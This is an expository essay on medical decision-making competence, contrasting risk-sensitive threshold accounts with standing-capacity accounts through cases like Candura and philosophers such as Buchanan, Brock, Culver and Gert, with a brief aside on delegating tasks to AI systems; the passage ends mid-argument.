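# Competence as a threshold or a standing capacity in deciding who may act autonomously

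## What it means to be competent to decide

In medicine and law, a person is competent if she has enough decision-making ability for others to treat her decision as binding. The question comes up most often when a patient refuses a treatment that would help. If she is competent, her refusal stands even when everyone around her thinks it a mistake; otherwise, someone else decides for her. Some writers use "competence" for a judge's ruling and "decision-making capacity" for a doctor's finding. Many others use the terms interchangeably, and the psychiatrist Appelbaum (2007) points out in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* that neither profession keeps to the distinction consistently.

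Rosaria Candura, a 77-year-old widow in Massachusetts, was a patient of this kind. In the spring of 1978 she had gangrene in her right foot and lower leg, and her doctors wanted to amputate without delay. She agreed, then withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation. She agreed a second time in May, then changed her mind. She told people that she had been unhappy since her husband died, that she did not want to burden her children or live as an invalid, and that she doubted the operation would cure her, since earlier ones had not stopped the gangrene. She was also confused on some subjects, and her sense of time was distorted. Her daughter asked a probate court for temporary guardianship so she could consent in her mother's place, and the judge granted it.

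In *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978), the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed an order that would have allowed Candura's leg to be amputated without her consent. The judges accepted that most people would think her refusal unfortunate, but they found no evidence that her confusion affected her grasp of this particular choice. She knew that refusing would very likely kill her soon. Two psychiatrists had testified, one calling her competent and the other incompetent, and both told the court that they differed in philosophy. They had much the same facts about her mind but disagreed about how far a doctor should protect her from her own decision.

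### What the judgment is for

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, describe competence as a gatekeeping concept that doctors use to separate patients whose consent they must seek from those for whom they need permission from another source. If a competent patient lacks information, the remedy is to give it to her, but if she is incompetent, the information goes to a surrogate who decides on her behalf.

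According to Appelbaum, doctors should first try to remove the cause of a patient's incompetence, which may be only a fever or a sedative. If the patient remains incompetent, doctors in American practice look for an advance directive, in which the patient may have chosen a treatment or named a surrogate while still competent. If there is none, they turn to the family, usually the spouse first, then the adult children. A surrogate need not force treatment on an unwilling patient, whose wishes still matter.

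Courts and doctors presume that an adult is competent until there is reason to think otherwise, so they don't run this check on every decision. In Candura's case, her daughter had to prove that her mother was incompetent. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, the philosopher den Hartogh (2015) gives a practical reason for the presumption, that constant testing would be impossible, and a moral one, that people can treat each other as equals only on this basis. But the presumption also lets impairment go unnoticed. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients which estimated that as many as 48 percent were unable to consent; the clinical team had identified only about a quarter of them. The presumption also means that competence is questioned mainly when a patient refuses treatment. Nobody questioned Candura's until she withdrew her consent. Den Hartogh accepts this imbalance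 because the alternative, examining everybody, would be even more paternalistic.

### The four abilities

*Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988) lists four related skills that make up the legal standards for competence, and most later work builds on this list.

Expressing a choice is the simplest ability. A patient with locked-in syndrome may understand everything her doctors tell her but be unable to tell them what she wants, even by blinking. A patient whose illness makes her keep changing her mind may also lack this ability, though Candura's wavering did not count against her.

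Understanding means grasping the facts. The examiner explains the illness, the treatment and the alternatives, then asks the patient to repeat them in her own words. A patient considering an amputation does not understand the decision if, after a careful explanation, she cannot say that the operation would remove her leg.

Appreciation, which is harder to define, means believing that the facts apply to oneself. In *Decision-Making Capacity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawkins and Charland describe an elderly woman with dementia who can report that surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet because she may otherwise die, but then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. The judges in Candura's case contrasted Candura with a patient in an earlier Tennessee case who wanted both to live and to refuse an amputation, and did not see that she had to choose.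 Disbelieving a doctor is not always a failure of appreciation, since a Christian Scientist who trusts prayer over surgery holds a religious belief and has not lost touch with reality.

Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences in light of what one cares about. A patient shows it when he can explain why a few months at home would suit him better than a longer life in hospital. The examiner is supposed to judge how he reached his answer, not the answer itself, since patients have a right to make choices that others find unreasonable. The standard for how good the reasoning must be is usually left vague, understandably, because a strict one would disqualify many ordinary people.

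Nearly everyone in the field agrees that a competent patient needs all four abilities to some degree, but whether the four are enough is disputed. Hawkins and Charland recount a small study of ten young women with anorexia nervosa, who took the most widely used structured interview for assessing the four abilities. The women scored about as well as healthy people, but they also told the researchers that thinness mattered more to them than family, friends or life itself. Many people find it very hard to call these patients competent to refuse treatment, but it is just as hard to explain what ability they lack without condemning their values or treating the diagnosis as proof of incompetence.

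### From degrees to a verdict

People have these abilities to different degrees, but an operation either goes ahead or doesn't. Someone must have the final say, and no one can have it only partly. Assessors must therefore draw a line across a continuum and treat everyone above it alike. To borrow an example from Faden and Beauchamp, an experienced surgeon is probably better equipped to consent to surgery than a frightened young soldier, but if both are above the line, their decisions count equally.

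Drawing that line requires value judgments about which abilities matter, how much of each is enough, and what test will show it. Once those are settled, whether a given patient passes is a factual question. Den Hartogh complains that many writers skip the second judgment. They call a person competent if she can understand and weigh the relevant information, but never specify how well she must do so. If they meant perfectly, few people would ever be competent to decide anything. Appelbaum would set the bar low enough that only patients at the very bottom of the range fall below it, because democracy rests on the assumption that the vast majority of people can run their own lives.

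### Relative to the task, the risk or the option

Doctors used to judge the whole person, and could set aside a patient's wishes because of a psychiatric diagnosis or just because the patient refused good advice. That changed in the second half of the twentieth century, when informed consent took hold. Under this doctrine, a doctor must explain a treatment and get the patient's free agreement to it. Because patients now had decisions to make, doctors needed a fair way to tell who could make them, and they began to judge only whether a patient could make a particular decision at that time.

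Competence is now widely accepted to be relative to the decision. This phrase covers three separate claims, and people who accept one often accept the others without noticing.

The least controversial claim about competence is that it is relative to a task. If someone calls a man incompetent, Faden and Beauchamp suggest, the proper reply is to ask what he is incompetent to do. He may be able to choose his own diet but unable to manage his estate. Competence also depends on circumstances. Fogal and Schwan (2023) explain in *Ditching decision-making capacity* that the same patient may cope with a decision when rested and fail when exhausted. Other abilities vary in the same ways. A person who can kick a football may be unable to solve a Rubik's cube, and cannot kick the football with two broken legs.

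Risk-relativity is the stronger claim that, of two decisions equally hard to understand, the more dangerous one requires more ability. Fogal and Schwan isolate the effect of risk by imagining two patients, Hansel and Gretel, who have the same abilities and face equally complex choices. Both have moderate paranoia and mania, and both refuse to have an infected toe amputated, partly because they distrust the medical team. Another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill Hansel, who has other illnesses, while Gretel's would be treatable. Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal. A risk-relative standard gives that result by classing only Hansel as incompetent, and they object to this classification. In their view, the danger is a reason to protect Hansel, but it does not make his decision any less his own than Gretel's.

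Hansel and Gretel are useful because they separate risk from complexity more cleanly than most real cases, where dangerous treatments tend to be complicated too. Faden and Beauchamp illustrate task-relativity with patients who can understand simple low-risk procedures but not technologically complicated high-risk ones, so complexity and risk rise together. If complexity alone explains the difference, the example doesn't support a bar that rises with risk alone. Even people who agree that the bar should rise may disagree about why. Alec Buchanan (2004) writes in *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment* that the usual explanation is that assessors are balancing autonomy against the patient's best interests. A rival explanation is that they want more room for error when the consequences are serious.

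The third claim is that competence is option-relative, meaning that a patient might be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Den Hartogh shows that this does not have to follow from risk-relativity, even though refusing is often the dangerous option. One can hold that a deadly option makes the whole choice more demanding, whichever option the patient picks. On this view, a patient who lacks the ability to make that choice can neither validly accept nor validly refuse, and a surrogate has to consent even to the treatment she wants.

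Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, accept that competence is relative to the task but go no further. They count two decisions as the same kind when anyone who understands and appreciates what is relevant to one also understands and appreciates what is relevant to the other. Consenting to an operation and refusing it are therefore the same kind of decision, and a person is competent to do both or neither. Risk does not affect competence either, because the prospect of greater harm from a mistake does not by itself make the relevant information harder to grasp. The position is consistent, but it means that incompetence cannot be the reason for overruling Hansel while respecting Gretel.

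### Authority and paternalism

Competence gives a person decision-making authority, the standing to have her decision respected even when others think it mistaken. Den Hartogh uses traffic law to explain that this authority does not depend on the content of the decision. A government with the authority to choose a side of the road may choose left or right, and drivers must comply either way. Doctors who go along with a patient only when she chooses sensibly are agreeing with her rather than recognising her authority. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) notes in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that competent adults may make poor investments and may refuse an amputation that would save their lives. Authority can still have limits. A sergeant, for example, may order a soldier to advance under fire but not to empty his pockets.

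Overriding a person's wishes for her own good is paternalism. Philosophers call it soft when she is not competent and hard when she is, and many accept the soft kind but reject the hard. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a bystander may stop a man from stepping onto a bridge that is about to collapse, because the man does not want to fall and will be grateful once he hears why he was stopped. The philosopher Joel Feinberg concluded that soft paternalism is not really paternalism at all. That seems right about the bridge, but den Hartogh replies that it is much less convincing about a woman with dementia whose carers will not let her cook her own meals or spend her own money. No explanation will make her grateful, and she is right to feel that they are not respecting her wishes.

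The difference between soft and hard paternalism also depends on who set the threshold for competence and how. Suppose doctors require more ability from a patient because her choice is dangerous, find that she falls short, and override her. This is soft paternalism by definition. But the danger already counted in their judgment that she is incompetent, so their promise never to override a competent patient does not restrict them. Den Hartogh calls the ban on hard paternalism a tautology when the people applying it use a variable standard. Culver and Gert prefer to keep danger out of the judgment of competence and to admit openly that doctors may, on rare occasions, overrule a competent patient.

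### Two accounts of competence

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed the threshold account in *Deciding for Others* (1990). On this account, the ability a person needs in order to be competent to decide depends on a balance between self-determination and well-being, so a choice that puts more of the person's well-being at risk requires more ability.

Culver and Gert defend the standing-capacity account, on which a person's abilities alone determine whether she is competent to make a given kind of decision. Her competence is settled before she decides and does not depend on the stakes. Anyone who wants to overrule her because the outcome would be terrible needs a justification other than her incompetence.

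Anyone who lets an AI system act without approving each step faces a similar choice. Faden and Beauchamp's description of authorisation fits this kind of delegation. A person who authorises another hands over the right to act but keeps some of the responsibility, and may do so narrowly, for one procedure, or broadly, within general guidelines. They were writing about patients and doctors, so extending the description to software is an inference. A company that lets a system pay invoices unsupervised must decide how much ability is enough, and whether a system that has proved reliable on small invoices needs to show more before it pays large ones. The threshold account implies that it does, because a mistake would cost more. On the standing-capacity account, paying a large invoice may be the same task as paying a small one, in which case a spending limit is a separate precaution and not a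 judgement about the system's competence.

The parallel is weaker on the presumption of competence. Candura was presumed competent to decide about her own leg, and her daughter had to make the case that she wasn't. An AI system handling someone else's money has no comparable claim to be left alone, so whoever wants to let it act unsupervised has to show that it is competent.

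## Competence as a threshold that balances self-determination and well-being

The threshold account began with an observation about how assessors already behaved. In *Tests of competency to consent to treatment*, Roth, Meisel and Lidz (1977) sorted the tests then in use into five kinds. Depending on the test, a patient had to show any choice at all, choose something with a reasonable outcome, give rational reasons, be able to understand the treatment, or actually understand it. These tests can give different results for the same person. Someone who holds out an arm for an injection has shown a choice, yet may have no idea what is in the syringe. Using cases of psychiatric treatment, Roth, Meisel and Lidz found that the circumstances in which competence was questioned determined which tests assessors stressed and which they played down.

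Five years later, a US government commission on medical ethics turned this observation into advice. *Making Health Care Decisions* (President's Commission, 1982) argued that assessors should consider the consequences of a choice when deciding how much ability to require. Alan Meisel was involved again, as an assistant director on the commission's staff, which also included Dan Brock and Allen Buchanan, the philosophers who later wrote the best-known defence of the account.

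### The President's Commission

The Commission started with the rationale for informed consent, which assumes that patients do best when they understand their situation and take part in the decision. It noted that this is partly an empirical claim and is false for some patients, because they can't make decisions that advance their own interests. Most people would want protection if they ended up in that condition. But protecting such patients can mean ignoring what they say they want, which takes away some of their control over their own fate. Anyone who declares a patient incapable is therefore trading her self-determination against her well-being. The Commission complained that some writers missed this and treated capacity as having a meaning independent of the circumstances. That approach might work for infants and people in a coma, but it was inadequate for doubtful cases.

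Self-determination alone doesn't settle the doubtful cases either. The Commission imagined a man in the prime of life, full of plans, who has a heart attack while winning at poker and refuses to go to hospital until he has played out his hand. If his friends let him stay, he makes his own decision but will probably lose the long life he wants. Self-determination includes both making one's own decisions and reaching one's own goals, and here they conflict. The Commission observed that people who override a choice like his usually justify doing so by appealing to his well-being.

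The Commission rejected two simple standards. One would accept any preference a patient expresses. This would allow choices that rest on a serious mistake and defeat the patient's own aims, even though it looks respectful. The other would consider only whether the patient chose correctly, which would allow a doctor to declare anyone who disagreed incapable. A doctor who finds a choice unreasonable has grounds to begin an inquiry, which should then examine how well the patient understands and reasons. The level of understanding and reasoning required depends on what could go wrong. The same patient may be able to decide about a minor medication but not about the amputation of a gangrenous limb.

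This advice combines two ideas that later writers separated. The Commission wanted assessors to be more certain that the patient has the necessary ability when the consequences are serious. It also allowed them to require less ability when little is at stake. One can accept the demand for certainty and still think that the necessary ability never changes. A bank may want more proof of identity before a large withdrawal than before a small one, but it is checking the same fact both times. On the threshold account, the patient must also have greater ability when the stakes are higher.

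### Drane's sliding scale

In 1985, the ethicist James Drane turned the idea into a scale with three levels of danger and a test of competence for each. Culver and Gert reproduce his scale to criticise it.

| Level | Medical situation | What the patient must do |
|---|---|---|
| One | The treatment is safe and very beneficial, and there are few alternatives | Be aware of the situation and agree; there is no test of understanding |
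| Two | The diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or may not work, or there are alternatives, including no treatment | Understand the risks and outcomes of the options, and decide on that basis |
| Three | The patient's choice is life-threatening and seems irrational to doctors and the public | Give reasons that show she has thought through the medical issues and related them to her own values |

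At the third level, the patient's reasons need not be scientific or widely accepted, but they can't be purely private or idiosyncratic.

In *Patients’ Decision-Making Competence*, Schöne-Seifert (2017) applies the scale to a patient with severe dementia and a urinary infection. Antibiotics are safe and likely to help, so the patient can authorise them just by going along with the treatment, but she would have to pass a much harder test to refuse them. Drane gave two arguments for the scale: doctors have a moral duty to balance respect for a patient's autonomy against her benefit, and they already work this way. Schöne-Seifert, who opposes the scale, points out that the appeal to existing practice will not persuade anyone who thinks the practice is wrong.

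Drane's scale also measures different things at different levels. The second level tests understanding, while the third tests the quality of the patient's reasons, so a patient who understands everything could still fail the third by declining to explain herself. Drane showed how assessors might apply stricter tests to more dangerous choices, but he left it unclear why greater danger should require more of any one ability. Buchanan and Brock tried to explain why.

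### Buchanan and Brock's argument

Buchanan and Brock (1986) first published the argument as a long article in a special issue of the *Milbank Quarterly* on decisions for demented and dying patients, then developed it in *Deciding for Others*. Wikler's (1986) introduction to the issue explains that its articles grew out of work commissioned by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment for reports on life-sustaining care and dementia. Buchanan and Brock were therefore writing for policymakers, and they began with the purpose of assessing competence, which is to decide who needs a surrogate.

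In the chapter *Competence and incompetence*, Buchanan and Brock (1990) conclude that competence depends partly on an ethical choice, so psychologists could not establish it as an objective fact before the ethical discussion starts. Psychologists can find the most reliable way to tell whether a patient meets a standard, but choosing the standard means deciding when to take a decision away from someone.

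The threshold for competence has to balance the patient's well-being against her interest in running her own life. If an assessor sets it too low, some patients will suffer from choices they weren't able to make properly, and if he sets it too high, he takes decisions away from people who could have made them. Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of course notes on the book, adds that some assessors will inevitably lean towards one of these mistakes and some towards the other.

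A lower threshold for competence leaves more patients unprotected from their own poor choices, and a higher one takes away more decisions that patients could have made themselves. Where to set it depends on how bad each mistake would be, which varies by decision. If a poor choice would cause the patient a few days of discomfort, failing to protect her is a minor mistake, and overriding her would do more damage than it prevents. If the choice would kill her, the same failure is far worse. The threshold should therefore rise with the expected harm, which depends on both how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is.

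Buchanan and Brock think that people weigh well-being and self-determination differently and that no weighting is uniquely correct, so this reasoning does not yield one right answer for each patient. Two careful assessors could agree about everything a patient understands and still disagree about her competence, as the two psychiatrists in Candura's case did.

They propose requiring different degrees of the same abilities instead of Drane's three tests. A low level is enough when other people judge that the patient's choice has a substantially better balance of benefits and risks than the alternatives. Their example is an otherwise healthy person who agrees to a low-risk procedure that will save her life. She needs a high level to refuse it, because that choice is substantially worse than an alternative. A middle level suits choices that look about as good as the alternatives. The President's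 Commission's example of a slipped disc would fit here, since doctors can treat it with surgery or with bed rest and medication, and even they may not know which is better.

The assessor then examines how the patient reached her decision. She passes if she understands and reasons well enough for that level, even if the assessor would have chosen differently. Her choice helps determine how well she must reason, but the assessor should not use it to judge how well she did. An assessor alarmed by a refusal may find it hard to judge her reasoning separately from her choice.

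### Why not a fixed minimum?

The Stanford notes list five reasons that Buchanan and Brock give for rejecting a single minimum for every decision in favor of a variable standard. A variable standard is closer to how people judge competence in other areas of life, suits the practical demands of informed consent, and fits existing law. It also confines a finding of incompetence to a particular context and allows a better balance between well-being and self-determination.

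These reasons are not equally strong. The appeals to ordinary judgment, medical practice and existing law will persuade only people who already think those are sound. Judging someone incompetent only in a particular context is better than judging the whole person incompetent, but a fixed minimum can also be limited to a context, as Culver and Gert's is.

The main argument for a threshold that varies with risk is that it balances self-determination and well-being better than a fixed minimum does. If a fixed minimum is low enough to let a confused patient choose her own cold remedy, it also lets her refuse a life-saving operation. Raising it enough to prevent that refusal would also stop her from choosing the remedy. Supporters of a fixed minimum have to accept one of these results or find another justification for intervening when a competent patient is about to do herself great harm.

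### A worked example

A simple formula makes the argument easier to check. It is a reconstruction of Buchanan and Brock's reasoning, with invented numbers. Assessors should honour the patient's choice when

(patient's error rate − surrogate's error rate) × harm ≤ value of self-determination

An error here is a choice that defeats the patient's own interests. The left side is the extra harm expected from letting her decide, and the right side is what she loses if someone else decides for her.

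Suppose that a patient would make such an error 10 percent of the time and her surrogate 2 percent, and that self-determination has a value of 1. If an error would do 5 units of harm, the extra expected harm from letting her decide is 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, which is less than 1, so her choice stands. If an error would do 20 units of harm, the extra expected harm is 1.6, so the surrogate decides. The patient's ability is the same in both cases, but the surrogate decides once the harm exceeds 12.5 units.

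The same formula gives the competence threshold. A patient may decide for herself with an error rate of up to 22 percent when the harm is 5, but only up to 7 percent when the harm is 20.

Something similar happens in hospitals. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, describes a woman with anorexia nervosa who had trouble swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist clarified that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Because the assessors were different people, the new estimate of risk may not fully explain the change. But several psychiatrists in the study described setting a higher threshold for capacity when a decision was dangerous, and one called it a sliding scale.

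This form of the argument also reveals two difficulties. The first is that a patient's competence depends on how well her surrogate would choose for her. If her son's error rate were 6 percent instead of 2, the extra expected harm in the dangerous case would fall to 0.8, and she would keep her decision. She would count as competent because her son is a poor judge of what is good for her. A defender can avoid this by using the error rate of a typical surrogate, but then some patients will lose decisions to relatives who choose no better than they do.

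The other, more serious difficulty is that the example gives self-determination the same value whatever the decision, and the bar rises only because of this. In *Values Underlying Informed Consent*, the chapter on the two values, the President's Commission insisted that people have a claim to make their own choices even if an expert or a computer could choose better for them. In the formula, this claim keeps the right side above zero even when the surrogate never errs. But the Commission added that the claim matters particularly when the subject is as important as health. If so, the value of self-determination should also rise with the stakes. If it grows in proportion to the harm, from 1 to 4 as the harm goes from 5 to 20, the patient keeps her decision in both cases, since 1.6 is less than 4.

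Schöne-Seifert gives a reason to think that the importance of deciding for oneself rises with the stakes. Some medical decisions, such as those about having children or the end of life, shape a person's whole life and depend more on that person's values than on a doctor's expertise. These are also often the decisions with the most to lose. Buchanan and Brock therefore need the harm of a mistake to grow faster than the importance of deciding for oneself. That is easy to believe about the poker player, whose wish to finish his hand has little to do with the life he wants, but less so about a cancer patient who prefers a few good months at home to a longer time in treatment.

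### Risk by the patient's own values

The formula also does not specify who decides how bad an outcome would be. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, argues that the patient should. He accepts that riskier choices require more ability, but he measures risk by how much an outcome would damage the patient's own plans for her life. He wants to use the account to protect people from interference.

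Roberts distinguishes three ways that others can interfere with a person. They can check whether she is competent, delay her while they check, or stop her permanently. A right only against being stopped permanently would protect her little, because doctors could keep testing and delaying her whenever she tried to act. Delay matters because people care about when they finish their projects, as well as whether they finish them. Roberts therefore gives a person a right against all three once she has shown that she is competent to do something. To show competence, she must be able to learn the relevant facts, work out how to achieve her ends, and form and revise a plan for her life, all to the degree that the risk requires.

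His main example involves two people who ask surgeons to remove healthy limbs. Sandra has wanted to lose her lower leg for a long time. She has tried living with crutches and a wheelchair, and she accepts the inconvenience. Since the operation fits her plans, it carries little risk by her own standards, and she has to meet only a low threshold of competence. The other patient is a barista who does card tricks and still dreams of becoming a full-time magician. He hates to depend on other people, yet he wants a surgeon to amputate his hand. Because the operation would wreck what he says he values, his threshold is high, and he fails to meet it, though he might have met Sandra's.

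Roberts expects the objection that this forces the magician to live by his own values when he should be free to act against them. He more or less accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. He argues that autonomy is more than an absence of obstacles, because a creature that simply followed its impulses might face none and still not be autonomous. The magician can also go ahead if he shows enough ability.

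This works well against doctors who treat an unusual wish as a sign of incompetence, but less well for people whose values are changing. Roberts counts the ability to revise a life plan as part of competence, but a person revising hers will often choose something that conflicts with the old plan, and will face a higher threshold at that moment. The psychiatrist may be unable to tell whether she has given up on magic or only forgotten about it for an afternoon.

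Illness can also distort the values used to set the threshold. If the risk depends on patients' own values, the young women with anorexia who valued thinness above life would need only modest decision-making ability to count as competent to refuse food, since refusing it threatens little that they care about. Roberts could reply that the illness has damaged their capacity to form a life plan. But then the assessor has to judge which of their values to trust before assessing the risk, and Roberts wanted to spare patients that kind of judgment.

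### Does the account hide paternalism?

Published opinion is almost evenly divided on whether the threshold for competence should rise with risk. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found 41 peer-reviewed publications that took a side, 22 of them in favour. Supporters mostly relied on the idea's intuitive appeal and practical merits, while opponents worried most about paternalism.

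Critics of a competence threshold that balances self-determination and well-being object that a finding of incompetence conceals the real reason for overriding a patient. Schöne-Seifert argues that nobody can tell from such a finding whether the patient lacked ability or the doctors wanted to prevent harm. Culver and Gert similarly accuse Buchanan and Brock of building the rationality of a choice into the competence of the person who makes it. Schöne-Seifert adds that supporters of the threshold don't say exactly what a patient would have to do to pass when the stakes are highest. There may be choices, such as suicide, for which they would never find anyone competent enough.

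Schöne-Seifert also finds a fault at the bottom of the scale, where a severely demented patient who agrees to a harmless treatment counts as competent only because nobody objects to her choice. If the patient chose something dangerous, the doctors would take over the decision. Schöne-Seifert calls this illusory autonomy. She thinks that carers should follow such a patient's wishes wherever they can, but without pretending that the patient has authorised the treatment, because the pretence obscures who is responsible for it.

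Buchanan and Brock acknowledge the paternalism, most clearly in their dispute with Joel Feinberg. Feinberg opposed hard paternalism but hoped to require greater competence for dangerous choices, because assessors make mistakes and mistakes about dangerous choices do more harm. Schöne-Seifert reports their reply that a higher threshold will protect some incompetent patients but will also override some competent ones by mistake. Anyone who accepts this trade-off is putting the prevention of harm ahead of autonomy. Buchanan and Brock accept it, and think Feinberg should admit that he does too.

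Schöne-Seifert believes that Feinberg had a better defence than others allowed. If a higher bar for competence prevents many harms that people never competently chose, and wrongly overrides only a few competent people, then even someone who ranks autonomy first might support it. She rejects this defence for medicine because she thinks the necessary ability is already known to be that of an ordinary person, and that requiring more will always override some people who have it. When an assessor is unsure whether a patient meets that standard, she would have him look for stronger evidence rather than change the standard.

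So Buchanan and Brock are open with their readers, but a patient whose doctor records only that she lacks capacity will not learn that she would have passed if her illness had been less dangerous.

Buchanan and Brock reply by appealing to existing law. Culver and Gert quote them as conceding that, if everyone were starting afresh, the ordinary meaning of "competence" would count in favour of treating it as a property of the person. But doctors and judges already work under a rule that they must respect a competent patient's informed choice. Buchanan and Brock fear that a new rule letting doctors override competent patients whose choices are irrational enough would lead to "an intolerable level of abuse", especially of patients with unusual values. This fear is reasonable, but the threshold account leaves room for the same abuse. A doctor who can't override a competent patient can still describe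 her choice as dangerous and raise the standard for competence until she fails to meet it.

In *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, Kim and Berens (2023) defend a variable threshold for competence by comparing its mistakes with those of a fixed one. They use a scale of ability from 0 to 100, with a middle zone where assessors can't be sure who is competent. They place the fixed threshold at the midpoint of this zone because it must ignore risk. The variable threshold is lower for safe decisions and higher for dangerous ones, so it wrongly disqualifies more competent people than the fixed threshold when decisions are dangerous, but fewer when they are safe. Since safe decisions are much more common, Kim and Berens conclude that the fixed threshold wrongly disqualifies competent people more often overall.

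This shows that a fixed bar isn't automatically more respectful than a variable one, but the comparison depends on how high the fixed bar is. A fixed bar as low as Appelbaum's might disqualify fewer competent people than a variable bar, even when the decision is safe. Adults are presumed competent, so assessors rarely examine anyone over a trivial decision, and many of the mistakes that Kim and Berens attribute to a fixed bar would never happen. Simply counting mistakes also treats losing the choice of a cold remedy as equal to losing the choice about an amputation.

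The charge of hidden paternalism is strongest when no patient could pass the test. In the worked example, when the harm is raised to 100, a patient can keep her decision only if her error rate is within one percentage point of her surrogate's. If nobody in her position could meet that standard, her ability no longer affects who decides, and it is misleading to say that she lost the decision because she lacked ability. Drane's top level avoids this problem, at least in principle, because a patient can pass by giving reasons that connect her choice to her values. Candura's reasons for refusing the amputation might have been enough to pass.

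Den Hartogh would keep the balancing but drop the threshold. He thinks doctors who use a variable threshold are really weighing several things: the harm, how much the decision matters by the patient's own values, how far overruling her would infringe her autonomy, and her decision-making ability. He wants them to do this openly, even though it means giving up the sharp line between soft and hard paternalism. A doctor who did so could tell a patient that she understands her illness fairly well, but not well enough for him to let her risk her life, and she could then argue with him about the risk.

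## Competence as a standing capacity

Culver and Gert also want doctors to be open about danger, but unlike den Hartogh, they treat competence as a yes-or-no question. On their account, as on several others, a person is either competent or not before she makes any choice.

### From a general status to a particular ability

The broadest version treats competence as a status that covers all of a person's decisions. Some areas of law still use it. If a judge finds that a man can't manage his affairs, a guardian may take over decisions about his money, his housing and much else at once. Doctors once relied similarly on the mini-mental state examination, in which patients say where they are and count back from 100 in sevens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experts now consider it too general to settle whether someone can make a particular treatment decision.

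A status is easy to check, but it may not match a person's ability. Faden and Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, imagine Carol, a 19-year-old whose twin sister needs a kidney after a car accident. Carol has expected this for years. She discusses it with the surgeons and her friends, then agrees to donate one of hers. But in her state nobody under 21 can consent to surgery, and her parents sue the hospital. Carol understands what she is doing and chooses it freely, yet her consent has no legal effect. Faden and Beauchamp accept that age is a convenient stand-in for maturity and judgment, which are harder to measure. They also argue that "generally incompetent" is shorthand for being unable to do a long list of ordinary things, such as making purchases or protecting one's property.

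A narrower version sets one minimum level of ability for a whole field of decisions. Schöne-Seifert defends such a minimum for medicine and sets it at the abilities of an ordinary person. A patient needs to grasp ideas such as death, risk and uncertainty, remember and compare what she hears, and have values on which to base the comparison. The argument for this level is moral. Serious medical choices are partly choices about how to live, and ordinary people are entitled to make those. Evidence that most people are bad at probabilities would therefore not show that the minimum is too low.

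Culver and Gert tie competence more closely to the decision. A woman may be able to make decisions whose consequences are immediate but not ones whose consequences are years away. They hold the standard constant, since she must always understand and appreciate the relevant information, but that information varies with the kind of decision.

### Why a competent person's choice should stand

People who meet the standard gain a right, and the strength of that right affects how much the standard matters. Faden and Beauchamp base their gatekeeping standard on respect for autonomy, so a competent patient under pressure from relatives should keep the decision and get help resisting them.

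A fixed standard still reflects some balance between patients' health and their autonomy, but that balance is the same for everyone, and an assessor who is frightened by a particular refusal can't change it.

The classic case against overruling competent people comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds at least two principles in what Mill called "one very simple principle". The first is that preventing harm to others can justify compulsion. The second, which matters here, is that a person's own good never justifies compelling them.

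Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, reconstructs two of Mill's reasons for letting people make their own choices. People usually know their own interests, talents and feelings better than any official does, so an outsider who interferes will probably get it wrong. People also develop judgment by using it, much as they develop muscles, so they need the freedom to make foolish choices. Both reasons depend on what is usually good for the person choosing, so they don't show that interference always does more harm than good. Mill himself made an exception for a man who agrees to sell himself into slavery.

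Feinberg wanted a right with no such gap, and he modelled it on the sovereignty of nations. The ability to govern oneself comes in degrees, but the authority to do so is absolute within its borders. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty just as a squadron of jets over its capital does, though less seriously, and the convenience of the fishing is no excuse. Likewise, a person's life belongs to him, so the decision about what to do with it is his, even when he will predictably decide badly. Feinberg contrasts this with a compromise in which autonomy and well-being have equal standing and others weigh one against the other when the two conflict. Buchanan and Brock's compromise is similar, but they do the weighing when deciding who is competent.

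If the right to sovereignty over oneself is all or nothing, a seat belt law violates it as surely as a law about whom to marry. Feinberg suggests avoiding this awkward result by limiting the right to important decisions, which is better than admitting that small violations are acceptable.

In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson thinks that no right can be absolute in this way. He imagines a man falling from a tall building. As the man falls, someone in an office shoots him for target practice. The shot violates his right to life but shortens his life by only a second or two. Violations of the right to choose also vary in size, from a seat belt law to a theocracy that regulates every part of life. Arneson considers it fanatical to forbid a slight interference that would save someone from an enormous loss.

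Arneson also shows that Feinberg's protection is weaker than the talk of sovereignty suggests. In his later work, Feinberg treated competence as a minimum that nearly all adults meet. But he protected a competent adult's choice only if it was "voluntary enough", and he required more voluntariness as the possible harm grew larger or harder to reverse. Mistakes of fact, strong emotion and careless thinking all make a choice less voluntary. Danger therefore raised the voluntariness he required but not the competence, so a patient might pass his test of competence and still have her decision overruled because she was too upset to make such a dangerous choice.

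### Culver and Gert's definition

Culver and Gert define competence by three mental tasks. A competent patient can understand the information relevant to the decision, appreciate how it applies to her own situation, and realise that someone is asking her to decide about the treatment. She is fully competent if she can do all three, and partly competent at best if she can do only some of them.

This definition doesn't refer to what a patient decides or how she decides it. Once she has shown that she is able to decide, she may make the decision by flipping a coin. Culver and Gert think an assessor who insists that she use her ability is judging her decision rather than her. Their definition is more permissive than Appelbaum and Grisso's list, which includes reasoning. Culver and Gert still think the two are broadly consistent, because Appelbaum and Grisso also disregard the choice itself.

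This definition is so undemanding that many people who are about to do themselves terrible harm will count as competent. Culver and Gert accept this. They reject the principle that a competent patient's refusal must always stand, and argue from two cases.

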